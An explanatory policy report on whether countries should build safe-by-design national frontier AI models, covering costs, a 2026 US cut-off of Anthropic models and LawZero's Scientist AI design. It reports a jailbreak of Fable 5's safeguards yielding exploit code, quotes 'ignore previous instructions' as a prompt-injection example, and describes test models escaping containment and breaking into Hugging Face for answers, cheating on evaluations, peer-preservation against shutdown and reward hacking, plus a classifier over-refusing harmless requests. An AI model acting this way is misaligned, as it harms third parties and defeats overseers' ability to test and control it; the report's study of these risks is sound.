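# Safe-by-Design National Frontier AI Models: Feasibility, Cost and the Case for Building One

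## What a safe-by-design national model is

A safe-by-design national frontier model would be a general-purpose AI model that a country or group of countries builds for itself. It would be about as capable as the world's best models, and its safety would come from how its developers train it. Nobody has built one, but the idea appears in public budgets, where it competes for money with a cheaper alternative.

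The cheaper option is to accept that most people will use foreign models and to pay for reliability tools, which test, monitor or filter AI models built by others. These tools work on whatever model people already use, but they leave the country dependent on a model whose training it had no say in and whose supply it does not control. Building its own model would end that dependence, but it could cost billions of dollars, and there is no assurance that anyone would prefer the result.

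Canada is trying some of both. The Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a public body that evaluates models and tracks risks, and a certification scheme to help buyers identify trustworthy products. It also promises, without naming a sum, to support research on Canadian models with "safety at their core". Djuric (2026), in *Canada bids to lead middle powers in AI sovereignty race*, interprets the strategy as a bid to lead the middle powers, meaning countries with real economic and technical weight other than the United States and China. Sean Mullin and Jaxson Khan, who helped design Canada's earlier programme for public computing power, have urged Ottawa not to rely on foreign-controlled models at all. According to The Logic, a Canadian business news outlet, they want it either to back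 the Toronto company Cohere or to pool computing power with other middle powers.

### How developers make a model

A modern AI model is a mathematical function that combines input text with billions of stored numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Before training, the weights are random, so the output is noise.

In pretraining, the first stage, developers feed the model an enormous body of text and, at each position, compare its probabilities with the token that came next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 if the probability was 50% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty and shifts all the weights in the direction that lowers it. After trillions of tokens, the model can continue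 almost any text, which requires much knowledge of facts, computer code and people.

A model that continues text does not reliably answer questions or finish tasks, so developers add reinforcement learning. They score many of the model's answers or attempts and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores may come from human ratings or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

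LawZero, a Montreal non-profit, sees the danger in these two stages. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that a model can pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that rewarding it for approved answers can produce anything from flattery to deception and resistance to being shut down.

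Discussions of a national model's cost use a few more terms. Training from scratch means starting from random weights. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, on new data or a new objective. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for download, so anyone can fine-tune it. Inference means running a finished model to produce answers or actions.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, counting only the weights that are active at each step. Training a model with ten billion active weights on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²² operations. A model with fifty times the active weights, trained on twenty times the text, takes a thousand times as many. Inference, which means running the trained model, takes only about two operations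 per weight per token, but the operator pays for them every time somebody uses the model.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A government that matched the best model of 2026 and then stopped spending would soon own an ordinary one. Critics of Bengio's plan argue that capabilities advance so fast, and cost so much to match, that his system may arrive too late to matter, according to 80,000 Hours' summary *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (2026). Politicians use "frontier" more loosely. The Government of Canada counts Cohere among "only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", although Cohere's models trail the strongest American ones.

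### Safety in the training and safety added afterwards

A model is safe by design if its safety follows from its training objective and structure. Most developers today instead train a model to imitate and please people, then train it further to refuse dangerous requests, and then add classifiers, which are models that sort text into permitted and forbidden. Bengio calls this a cat-and-mouse game, since a sufficiently capable model may find a way around each new safeguard.

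People also find ways around the patches. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users of open-weight models can get past built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means wording a request so that the safeguard fails. The developer cannot recall the weights once they are released.

LawZero proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which is trained to estimate accurately how likely statements are to be true, rather than to imitate or give pleasing answers. A team led by Bengio published the mathematical argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

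A safe-by-design model may still need filters. LawZero's own design includes a guardrail, a component that estimates the harm a proposed output or action could do and blocks it if the estimate is above a set threshold. LawZero wants the new training to produce a guardrail whose estimates people can trust because the model behind them has no aims of its own.

A safe-by-design model could still cause harm. LawZero's formal argument covers only the risk that the predicting model develops hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes and larger agents (AI systems that take actions as well as giving answers) built on top of the model. The argument also rests on assumptions that LawZero still proposes to test by experiment. For now, "safe by design" describes an intention supported by a mathematical argument, and a conventional model whose flaws have been patched well could do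 less harm in practice than a safe-by-design one.

People disagree about how much the stronger guarantee is worth. In an interview with Bengio for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on global risks, Rob Wiblin supposed that ordinary methods might improve the odds of a good outcome by 40 percentage points and leave a 10% chance of failure. He argued that removing the last 10% would be worth only a quarter as much. Bengio replied that going from 10% to zero is infinitely better on a logarithmic scale, and that the two approaches are compatible. Wiblin's arithmetic is right if ordinary methods achieve the 40 points, but Bengio's case for a separate line of research is strongest if they do not.

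### Home-built, frontier and safe by design are separate claims

Officials tend to conflate these claims, though any one of them can be true of a model without the others. When Canada and Germany announced funding for LawZero in September 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, praised "homegrown innovation" that would strengthen sovereign capacity and ensure that the next generation of AI is built safely and "on Canadian terms", as BetaKit reported in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026).

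Cohere's models are home-built but not safe by design, because the company trains them in the conventional way. Digital Journal's *Canada buying stake in AI firm Cohere to bolster tech sovereignty* (2026) explains that Cohere tries to set itself apart from OpenAI and Anthropic by serving businesses and governments. Its selling point is the secure handling of sensitive data. That was enough for the Canadian government to commit up to C$1.6 billion to an equity stake, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026).

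Anthropic's strongest models are at the frontier, but they are foreign to a Canadian or German customer, and Anthropic trains them in the usual way, by imitation and reward. Their foreign origin mattered in June 2026, when Anthropic pulled its top models from markets abroad after a US export directive, as Digital Journal's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026) noted.

The example of a model that is only safe by design is still being planned. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero wants to train models with fewer than ten billion weights from scratch, using the Scientist AI objective, and that they "won't be competitive". An Australian ministry that adopted one would have a model that was neither Australian nor at the frontier.

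Models can also be "home-built" to different degrees. The *Thomson Technical Report* gives "AI sovereignty" as the explicit goal of models that Thomson Reuters, a Toronto-based information company, made by further training Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. This approach does give a company some independence, because nobody can switch off weights it has already downloaded. But the adapted model starts from whatever Alibaba trained into it, and Alibaba decides whether to publish the next version.

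What a country should pay for depends on which of these properties it needs. If it mainly fears losing access, it can back a conventional domestic developer or keep copies of open-weight models. If it mainly wants to know whether safe-by-design training works, it may learn a good deal from small experimental models. Paying for a safe-by-design national frontier model is justified only if the country needs all three properties in the same system.

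### Five levels of ambition

Between buying tests and building a frontier model lie several intermediate projects. The table puts them in rough order of cost.

| Level | What the country pays for | Which model people use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluation and monitoring tools | Foreign models, unchanged |
| 2 | A guardrail model | Foreign models, with a domestic model checking what they do |
| 3 | An open-weight model fine-tuned for safety | Usually foreign weights, retrained and run at home |
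| 4 | A small model trained from scratch | A domestic model far below the frontier, mainly for research |
| 5 | A frontier model trained from scratch | A domestic model that can compete with the best |

Evaluation and monitoring tools (level 1) cost the least. The C$50 million for Canada's safety institute is spending of this kind. Evaluators can find faults and warn people about them, but fixing them is up to the foreign developer. Another problem, which Bengio stresses, is that frontier models can often recognise a test and behave differently during it.

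A guardrail model (level 2) can block an AI agent's actions. In the design Bengio describes in *Introducing LawZero*, the guardrail checks whether each action the agent proposes is likely to cause harm and, if so, rejects it. Bengio leaves society to decide how much risk to tolerate. Each check requires another model run, so inference costs grow with use. There is also a training cost, because the guardrail uses the Scientist AI model rather than a separate small one, and someone must first train that model by one of the methods at levels 3 to 5.

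Fine-tuning an open-weight model for safety (level 3) is the quickest way to get a capable, usable model. Bengio would take a large pretrained model, preferably from before its reinforcement learning, and continue training it with the Scientist AI objective. This gives up the mathematical guarantee, which for now requires training from scratch, but he thinks the result would "probably" be fine. It is hard to prove that the model has lost no ability. LawZero's researchers found that most open-weight models score worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. Thomson Reuters' project had a commercial purpose but gives an idea of the scale. It used no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at any one time.

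A small model trained from scratch (level 4) meets the conditions that the theory requires but is not competitive. Its value is as an experiment, because LawZero can compare its honesty and ability with those of an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data. Universities already train models of this size. Level 4 does not always cost more than level 3, since a long fine-tuning run on a very large model can use more compute than training a small one from scratch.

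The cost jumps at level 5, a full-scale model trained from scratch, which Bengio puts in the "billions". Jonathan Richard Schwarz, head of AI research at Thomson Reuters, gives a slightly lower figure in Imperial College London's *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach that could broaden access*, saying that a billion dollars "might just produce something that is competitive". Schwarz was promoting his own cheaper method, so he had a reason to make the alternative sound expensive, but Bengio wants the full-scale model built and gives no lower figure.

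LawZero is the clearest example today of an organisation with this goal, though it is only loosely committed to it. In July 2026 LawZero (2026) described its purpose as training "highly capable, transparent and safe models", while its vice-president Catherine Saine told Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, that the immediate aim was a guardrail for existing models and that "maybe at the end" there would be a totally new one. Canada and Germany have since committed up to C$300 million to what LawZero (2026) calls a fundamentally new form of AI, which could describe either a good guardrail model or a rival to ChatGPT.

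## Why a country might want its own model

Supporters of a national model give four main reasons. A foreign government can cut off the models that people rely on. A buyer has no say in how a developer makes its model safe. A country with its own technology can bargain for better terms. It may also gain an industry. Only the safety argument and one version of the bargaining argument are reasons to choose a safe-by-design model over a conventional one.

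### A foreign government can cut off access

The argument from access has three premises: the best models are becoming necessary for defence and the economy, the governments of the countries where they are built can cut off foreign access, and the models still available would be too weak to replace them. A country that accepts all three should want to own a model.

In June 2026 the United States showed that it could take away access to frontier AI models. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic reserved it for Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted companies and agencies use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

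Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

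The trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Lutnick gave a broader reason in his letter, which was that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models (Reuters, via the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

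The order relied on an unusually broad reading of the law. The Commerce Department had often used private letters like this one to restrict chip sales to particular buyers in China, but never one covering every foreigner, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Mayer Brown adds that the department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and that it had concluded in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the lawsuit did not settle the question.

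Allies got no special treatment. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", and the European Union had to discuss its own access with the White House, as The Next Web reported in *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). All the institutions were American, as Chatham House noted in *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

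Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to future models and had trained a classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane, which had represented Legion LegalTech, points out that Lutnick set no criteria for this and offered no notice or appeal.

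The public got its model back sooner than Europe's cybersecurity agency got the more powerful version:

| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2026 | The public, worldwide | Vetted Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | Approved US institutions |
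| September | The public, worldwide | Also ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency |

Accounts conflict on whether ENISA already had Mythos 5 before the order. Its spokesperson said Anthropic had invited the agency into Glasswing and then told it that it would no longer get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. ENISA was testing the model by 10 September, according to an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), but it did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

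The episode shows that a US administration can cut off every foreign user from a frontier model within hours, including those in allied countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to such models as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw in days. The US government had used similar powers before. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an order from President Trump, and that a French judge at the International Criminal Court lost access to American digital services when the United States sanctioned him.

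The motive is less clear. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration used export controls because they were the fastest way to deal with a domestic cybersecurity worry, and that it never seriously considered the effect on allies. Fortune (2026) suggested that the real target may have been Anthropic, which Trump had called an "out-of-control Radical Left AI company". The French council sees the controls as a deliberate extension of the American effort to contain rivals. The all-American list of 26 June fits the council's reading better than the view that the effect on allies was unintended, although a government in a hurry might well start with institutions it knows.

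If the dispute was with one company, a country could protect itself by using several suppliers. That protection seemed weaker on 26 June, when OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners at the government's request. Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, concluded that countries should "build out and diversify". That advice is compatible with both building a national model and using several suppliers.

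The episode also provides little evidence about whether the remaining models would have been good enough. Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days, and customers could still use Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A national model would have had to be better than those to help much.

A complete cut-off would hurt more. Woodward and Rogoyski report figures that suggest how much a country would lose, at least in hacking. The British and American government testing institutes compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot announced in July 2026, with the leading closed models. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The institutes also tested the models on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome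 browser that runs web programs. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would get less out of them than these scores suggest.

Anyone can run an open-weight model such as K3, so a national model is worth having as a fallback only if it is better or more trustworthy. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, gives two reasons to distrust open-weight models: nobody can reliably detect a backdoor that a developer has hidden in the weights, and Chinese companies may stop publishing their best models.

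That Washington can withdraw access is therefore the only one of the three premises that is firmly established. The claim that countries cannot do without the best models is still mostly a forecast. Woodward and Rogoyski, who take the danger seriously, concede that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate". A home-built model would remove only part of the dependence, because it would still run on imported chips that the United States also controls.

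### Buyers have no say over safety

When ENISA finally received Mythos 5, it gained a useful tool but no influence over how Anthropic trains the next model. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey make this point in *Access is Not Safety*, where they argue for a multinational partnership to build frontier models, partly because they see dependence on foreign suppliers as dangerous. On safety, they argue that the dangers of frontier models arise while developers train and test them, and that a partnership would give its members a say over training, oversight and the pace of development, which countries that only buy models lack. They conclude that mid-sized countries such as Sweden, which cannot build frontier models alone, should pool their resources to build them.

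Recent incidents are good evidence that the dangers of frontier models arise before any customer is involved. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their test. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. In June, the independent evaluator METR had reported that one of the same OpenAI models cheated so much that METR could not reliably measure its abilities.

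Woodward and Rogoyski draw a different lesson from the break-in at Hugging Face. They blame poor containment, because OpenAI had told the models to find complex paths through a computer system and had failed to enclose them. They argue that any organisation can practise containment on its own computers without owning a frontier model. Their account of the escape is fair, but it does not explain the cheating that METR found, which would have remained in the model even if the test environment had been sealed.

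Outsiders can have some influence over a developer's model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was among the testers that together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The institute did not decide how the model was trained, but a developer can fix flaws that testers report before launch.

In June, the US government obtained a new classifier and promises about future releases from Anthropic in less than three weeks, without building its own model. It could do this because Anthropic is subject to American law. Middle powers have far less influence over the company, though one with a large market can set conditions for selling there.

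Owning a model would give a country a say over that model only. A safe Swedish model, for example, would not have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. A safer national model could protect the ministries, hospitals and companies that used it. It would reduce the danger from other developers' models only if it replaced them or if their developers adopted its methods.

A public developer also might not use its influence to make the model safer. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey want developers to reward honesty and take care not to reinforce bad behaviour. They think a partnership of democracies might put more weight on trustworthiness, but concede that it would not lean towards safety by default. The French AI and Digital Council, for example, wants Europe to build its own frontier research capability, but attributes much of the talk of catastrophic AI risk to large technology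 companies' strategy for keeping the most advanced systems to themselves. A European laboratory founded on that view might well be less cautious than Anthropic.

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody, himself included, can guarantee that current methods will fail, but that even a 1% chance of something going very badly wrong is unacceptable to him. That is a strong reason to pay for research into other designs, including his. It becomes a reason to pay for a national frontier model only when smaller experiments suggest that his design works.

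### Safety as a bargaining card

Bengio also argues that countries with a safer form of AI would have something to bargain with in negotiations with those that lead in capability. He worries that one or two companies or states could end up with the power that advanced AI brings.

Governments already bargain over access to AI models. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told Japan's government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. A supplier can also give some customers slower service or lower usage limits, and a government could use such differences for its own purposes.

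Even a conventional national model could help a country get better terms for access to foreign models by serving as a fallback. Suppose an American model is worth $10 billion a year to a country that has no alternative. The country would give up almost that much, in money or political concessions, to keep it. If its own model could provide $6 billion of that benefit, the most the country would give up falls to $4 billion. The national model could therefore pay for itself even if hardly anyone used it.

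A national model is worth less to a country that can use open-weight models instead. If a free model already provides $5 billion of the benefit, building a national one adds only $1 billion a year. A national fallback is therefore worth much more to a country that cannot use Chinese models, for instance in its armed forces, than to one that can.

Safe-by-design technology would give a country a different kind of leverage, because the leading developers would want it for themselves. This forecast depends on the method working, those developers wanting it, and their having no easy way to get it elsewhere. The US government took a leading product off the market over a flaw in its safeguards, which suggests some demand for better ones. But that flaw concerned misuse by customers, which LawZero's mathematical argument does not cover. The break-in at Hugging Face is closer to the kind of failure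 LawZero hopes to prevent.

Exclusivity looks like the weakest part of the argument. Bengio's team has published its theory, and he told 80,000 Hours that the approach is "very close to the current design" and can reuse the tools behind the most advanced models. That would make it cheaper to build but also easier to copy. Leicht doubts that a small laboratory would even be the first to develop a better approach. He thinks that if one exists, a frontier developer with more computing power and talent will probably find it.

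Using Bengio's method as leverage in negotiations also conflicts with making the world safer. Bengio wants to prevent a catastrophe, and the most direct way is for OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals to adopt his method as soon as it works. A country that withheld it to get better terms would be keeping a safety measure from the developers of the most dangerous models. It could instead publish the method and offer its experience in applying it, but that would give it less leverage.

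The United States may also retaliate. Leicht expects that if middle powers made a serious attempt to reach the frontier, the United States would put pressure on trade and security cooperation and make tempting offers to individual members of the group. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a similar point about ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers depend on. Control of a bottleneck gives a country leverage only if it can withstand American retaliation.

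Bengio's concern about concentration already has a solid basis. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that two countries account for about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems. How much this matters to other countries depends on how much of an advantage the best systems give their owners. Leicht describes an extreme case in which that advantage is decisive, both militarily and economically. Every other country would then be at the owners' mercy and should build its own system at almost any cost. He thinks the logic is sound but the premises are disputable. A fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier, may be good enough, and the United States may be more reliable than it looked in June.

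If a third country owned a frontier model, power would be spread more evenly between states. But a government that controlled its country's model would also have more power at home, and its citizens would need protection from that too.

### POSCO and the hope of a new industry

In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea to put less emphasis on steel. The Bank was applying the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that a country should make what it can produce cheaply relative to its other options and import the rest. South Korea had no iron ore reserves and a small home market. Steelmaking needed a lot of capital and skilled workers, and Japan's Nippon Steel, the most efficient producer in the world, already served the largest market nearby. The US Export-Import Bank followed the advice and declined to lend to the planned steelmaker, POSCO.

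South Korea built its POSCO steelworks against the World Bank's advice. By 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel", and in 1986 POSCO signed a joint venture to modernise a US Steel plant in California. *Against Comparative Advantage* offers this example to governments that are now advised not to build their own AI models. Its author once took part in a British decision that "BritGPT", a national model, would be a poor use of public money, and now worries that such advice resembles the World Bank's.

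Comparative advantage can change, according to the essay. A country that invests in an industry acquires skills and suppliers, so its present weakness in AI is a poor guide to what it could do after ten years of effort. Since access to foreign models is uncertain and the stakes are high, the essay concludes that middle powers should place some bets on industries where they are weak. Japan already has a National Foundation Model Initiative, supported by SoftBank, Sony and Honda, and Germany and Saudi Arabia have announced projects of their own.

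POSCO shows that such bets can pay off, but one success does not establish how often they do, and the essay does not count the state-backed ventures that failed.

The usual reply is that AI changes faster than steel technology did. POSCO had twelve years between the World Bank's advice and the Bank's later praise, and a well-built steelworks stayed useful throughout. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of leading-edge AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, which compounds to a factor of between 16 (2⁴) and about 150 (3.5⁴) over four years. A laboratory that could afford to match the leaders today would need many times that budget to match them by the time it was fully staffed. Models are also superseded quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had a newer version by September.

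Supporters can answer that a steelworks should be compared with the engineers who trained the model and the computers they used, rather than with the model itself. The model may be out of date within a year, but the engineers and computers will still be there to train the next one. This is a good answer as long as the government keeps paying for new models. If it pays for only one, the engineers will probably leave for companies where they can train another.

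The markets for steel and AI also differ. A producer of slightly inferior steel can cut its price and still find buyers, but Leicht observes that AI companies just behind the frontier are struggling, and that one of them, Elon Musk's xAI, now rents out computing power to Anthropic. If most customers want the best model, a national laboratory could sell very little even if it learned a great deal. But if it succeeded, Leicht points out, the governments that took the early risk would own a valuable company, which he likens to the aircraft maker Airbus.

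POSCO overtook Nippon Steel, but *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes a more modest goal for national laboratories. It says they should improve on the best open-weight models and provide a fallback that is always available, rather than compete at the frontier, while their governments keep trying to secure access to American models. The POSCO analogy is therefore not enough to justify a national frontier model.

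A safe-by-design model might suit industrial policy better than a conventional one because it would be a different product. If banks and hospitals would pay extra for a model they could trust to tell the truth, its maker would not have to beat OpenAI on every test. Cohere already sells to cautious customers because of its data security, which suggests that the market exists, but no one can measure demand for honesty by design until a model that offers it is on sale.

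### Would another developer make the race worse?

Even if all four arguments succeeded, a national model could still leave the world less safe. Another well-funded competitor would give developers who fear being overtaken more reason to shorten their tests. It would also create another set of weights for spies to steal and add another party to any agreement to slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic repeated its calls for a global pause in AI development, which the Trump administration would not accept, according to Chatham House. A government that had just spent billions on a laboratory still behind the leaders would also have reasons to refuse a pause.

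The effect on the leading developers is a forecast, and it surely depends on how close the newcomer gets to them. OpenAI and Anthropic already compete with each other and with Chinese developers, so they are unlikely to skip a test because a laboratory in Montreal has trained a small experimental model. A rival that could take their customers would be more likely to make them skip one.

Supporters reply that a different design changes the incentives. In Bengio's plan, the same training is supposed to make the model both capable and honest, so a developer in a hurry would have no separate safety stage to cut short. This argument works for the Predictor, the part of the system that only estimates how likely statements are to be true, but it is less convincing for agents. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Rob Wiblin told Bengio that anyone could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it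 which action would achieve a goal. Bengio agreed and said that modified training could preserve the safety guarantees. However, a competitor could take the predictor and skip that training.

The pressure to catch up might also lead a country to abandon the safe design. Leicht, who has worked out in detail how middle powers might reach the frontier, recommends the conventional method because it is the only one known to get there. He considers LawZero's approach a long shot, suitable for a small part of a broad portfolio. If a parliament had paid for a frontier model and then saw the safe design fall behind, its own officials would also advise it to use the conventional method.

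Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that a multinational partnership could pursue strategies outside the short-term contest among private laboratories. Such a public developer would have no investors to satisfy, but it would answer to governments, which have pressing aims of their own. On 5 June 2026 the Trump administration told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology, and Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations, according to Chatham House. A week later, an export order from the same administration forced two models off the market over a suspected security flaw. State control can evidently push towards fewer limits or more caution, depending on what the government fears at the time.

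Supporters of a national model therefore face a trade-off. If the model is far behind the leaders, it will hardly affect the race, but it will also be a poor fallback and give the country little bargaining power. If it is close enough to serve those purposes, the safety objection applies in full. Research on the safe-by-design method partly avoids this trade-off, because a small model could provide evidence that the method works, which other developers could then adopt. But success in a small model would not prove that the method works at the scale of Mythos 5.

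## How a safe-by-design model would work

Scientist AI would use the same kind of neural network as today's models and mostly the same text, but LawZero would label the text differently and train the network towards a different objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the design without equations. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) adds the mathematics. It sets out requirements that a working system would have to meet and proves a theorem about such a system's safety, but it does not report a trained system.

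### Goals that nobody chose

The design is meant to keep a model from acquiring goals that nobody chose, which LawZero says can happen through both imitation and reward in ordinary training. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, so a model that imitates their text learns how they pursue goals as well as what they know. Bengio gave 80,000 Hours the example of "peer-preservation", in which models disobey instructions in order to stop people from shutting down other models. He blames imitation, because people protect their own kind and protecting another model earns no obvious reward. His explanation is plausible, but we cannot tell from the behaviour alone which stage of training produced it.

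Bengio worries that a model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to get a high score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It may also learn to pursue things that help with almost any task, such as staying switched on.

Bengio points out that even a forecasting model rewarded for every correct prediction over its lifetime could raise its score by lying today, if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. He therefore wants training to ignore the consequences of the model's answers, a principle LawZero calls consequence invariance. Under this principle, developers fix the data before training starts, then adjust the weights and choose which version to keep based only on how well the model fits those data.

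A commercial developer would find this rule hard to follow. If a company releases two versions and keeps the one customers prefer, it is selecting a model by the consequences of its answers, which the rule forbids. The company could still add observations from deployment to later training data, but only as further evidence for the model to explain.

### Separating claims from facts

Before training, software would rewrite the raw text as statements that are either true or false. Almost all of them would record that somebody said something, with the author, place and date. Bengio's team gives this example: "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". The Society did state this, so the record is true even though the claim is false.

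A much smaller set of statements has a different syntax, reserved for facts. These are direct measurements, computer-checked mathematical proofs and the outputs of programs. Bengio considers programs the most important source, because anyone can run one and check the output. The facts serve mainly to teach the network that this syntax means "this is so" rather than "somebody said this". He told 80,000 Hours that training could not work without these facts.

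The labels might also protect the system from prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions to an AI in a web page or document. The labelling software would record "ignore previous instructions" as something an author wrote, so the system would have no reason to obey it. An attacker could still target that software, and nobody has yet specified how it would work. Bengio expects a small percentage of wrong labels to make little difference.

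### Training towards the posterior

The Predictor, written Q, takes a statement y and its context x and returns a probability, Q(y | x). The target for that probability is the Bayesian posterior, which is what somebody who reasoned perfectly from given starting assumptions would conclude after seeing all the data:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here P₀ is the prior, which assigns a probability to every possible account of how the world works before any data arrive. It favours accounts with shorter descriptions. Dₙ is the dataset of n labelled records. Pₙ is the posterior, which gives most of its weight to the accounts that explain the records well and little to the rest.

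The training objective J is a penalty that must satisfy one condition:

J(Pₙ) = 0, and J(Q) > 0 for every other Predictor Q

The penalty is zero only if the Predictor's answer to every question matches the posterior. This condition does not specify the penalty's formula. Nobody can calculate the posterior for a large body of text, so developers cannot measure how far the Predictor is from it. They have to score the Predictor indirectly, by how well its explanations account for the records and whether its probabilities are consistent with one another.

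Explanations consist of latent variables, which are statements whose truth the data do not directly reveal. Whenever the data record that someone asserted a claim, the system must include "the claim is true" among the possible explanations and give it a probability. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations, for instance that the person was joking or had copied a rumour. The Predictor judges each proposal, so the Explainer can produce inventive proposals even if it is not reliable. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to a branch of computer science in which a limited but reliable checker tests the proofs of a powerful but untrusted prover.

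An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from counting claims. Suppose the data contain 1,000 posts about a lake, 980 of which say that its water is radioactive. The data also contain normal radiation readings from three separate instruments. A model trained only to continue these posts would call the water radioactive about 98% of the time.

The Predictor instead compares two explanations. Either the water is radioactive and people are reporting it, or the water is normal and people are repeating a false news story. Suppose each explanation starts with a 50% probability, and each instrument has a 5% chance of giving a wrong result.

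| | Water is radioactive | Water is normal, story is false |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of so many posts | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Probability of three normal readings | 0.05³ = 0.000125 | 0.95³ ≈ 0.857 |
| The three multiplied together | 0.000056 | 0.129 |
| Posterior probability | 0.04% | 99.96% |

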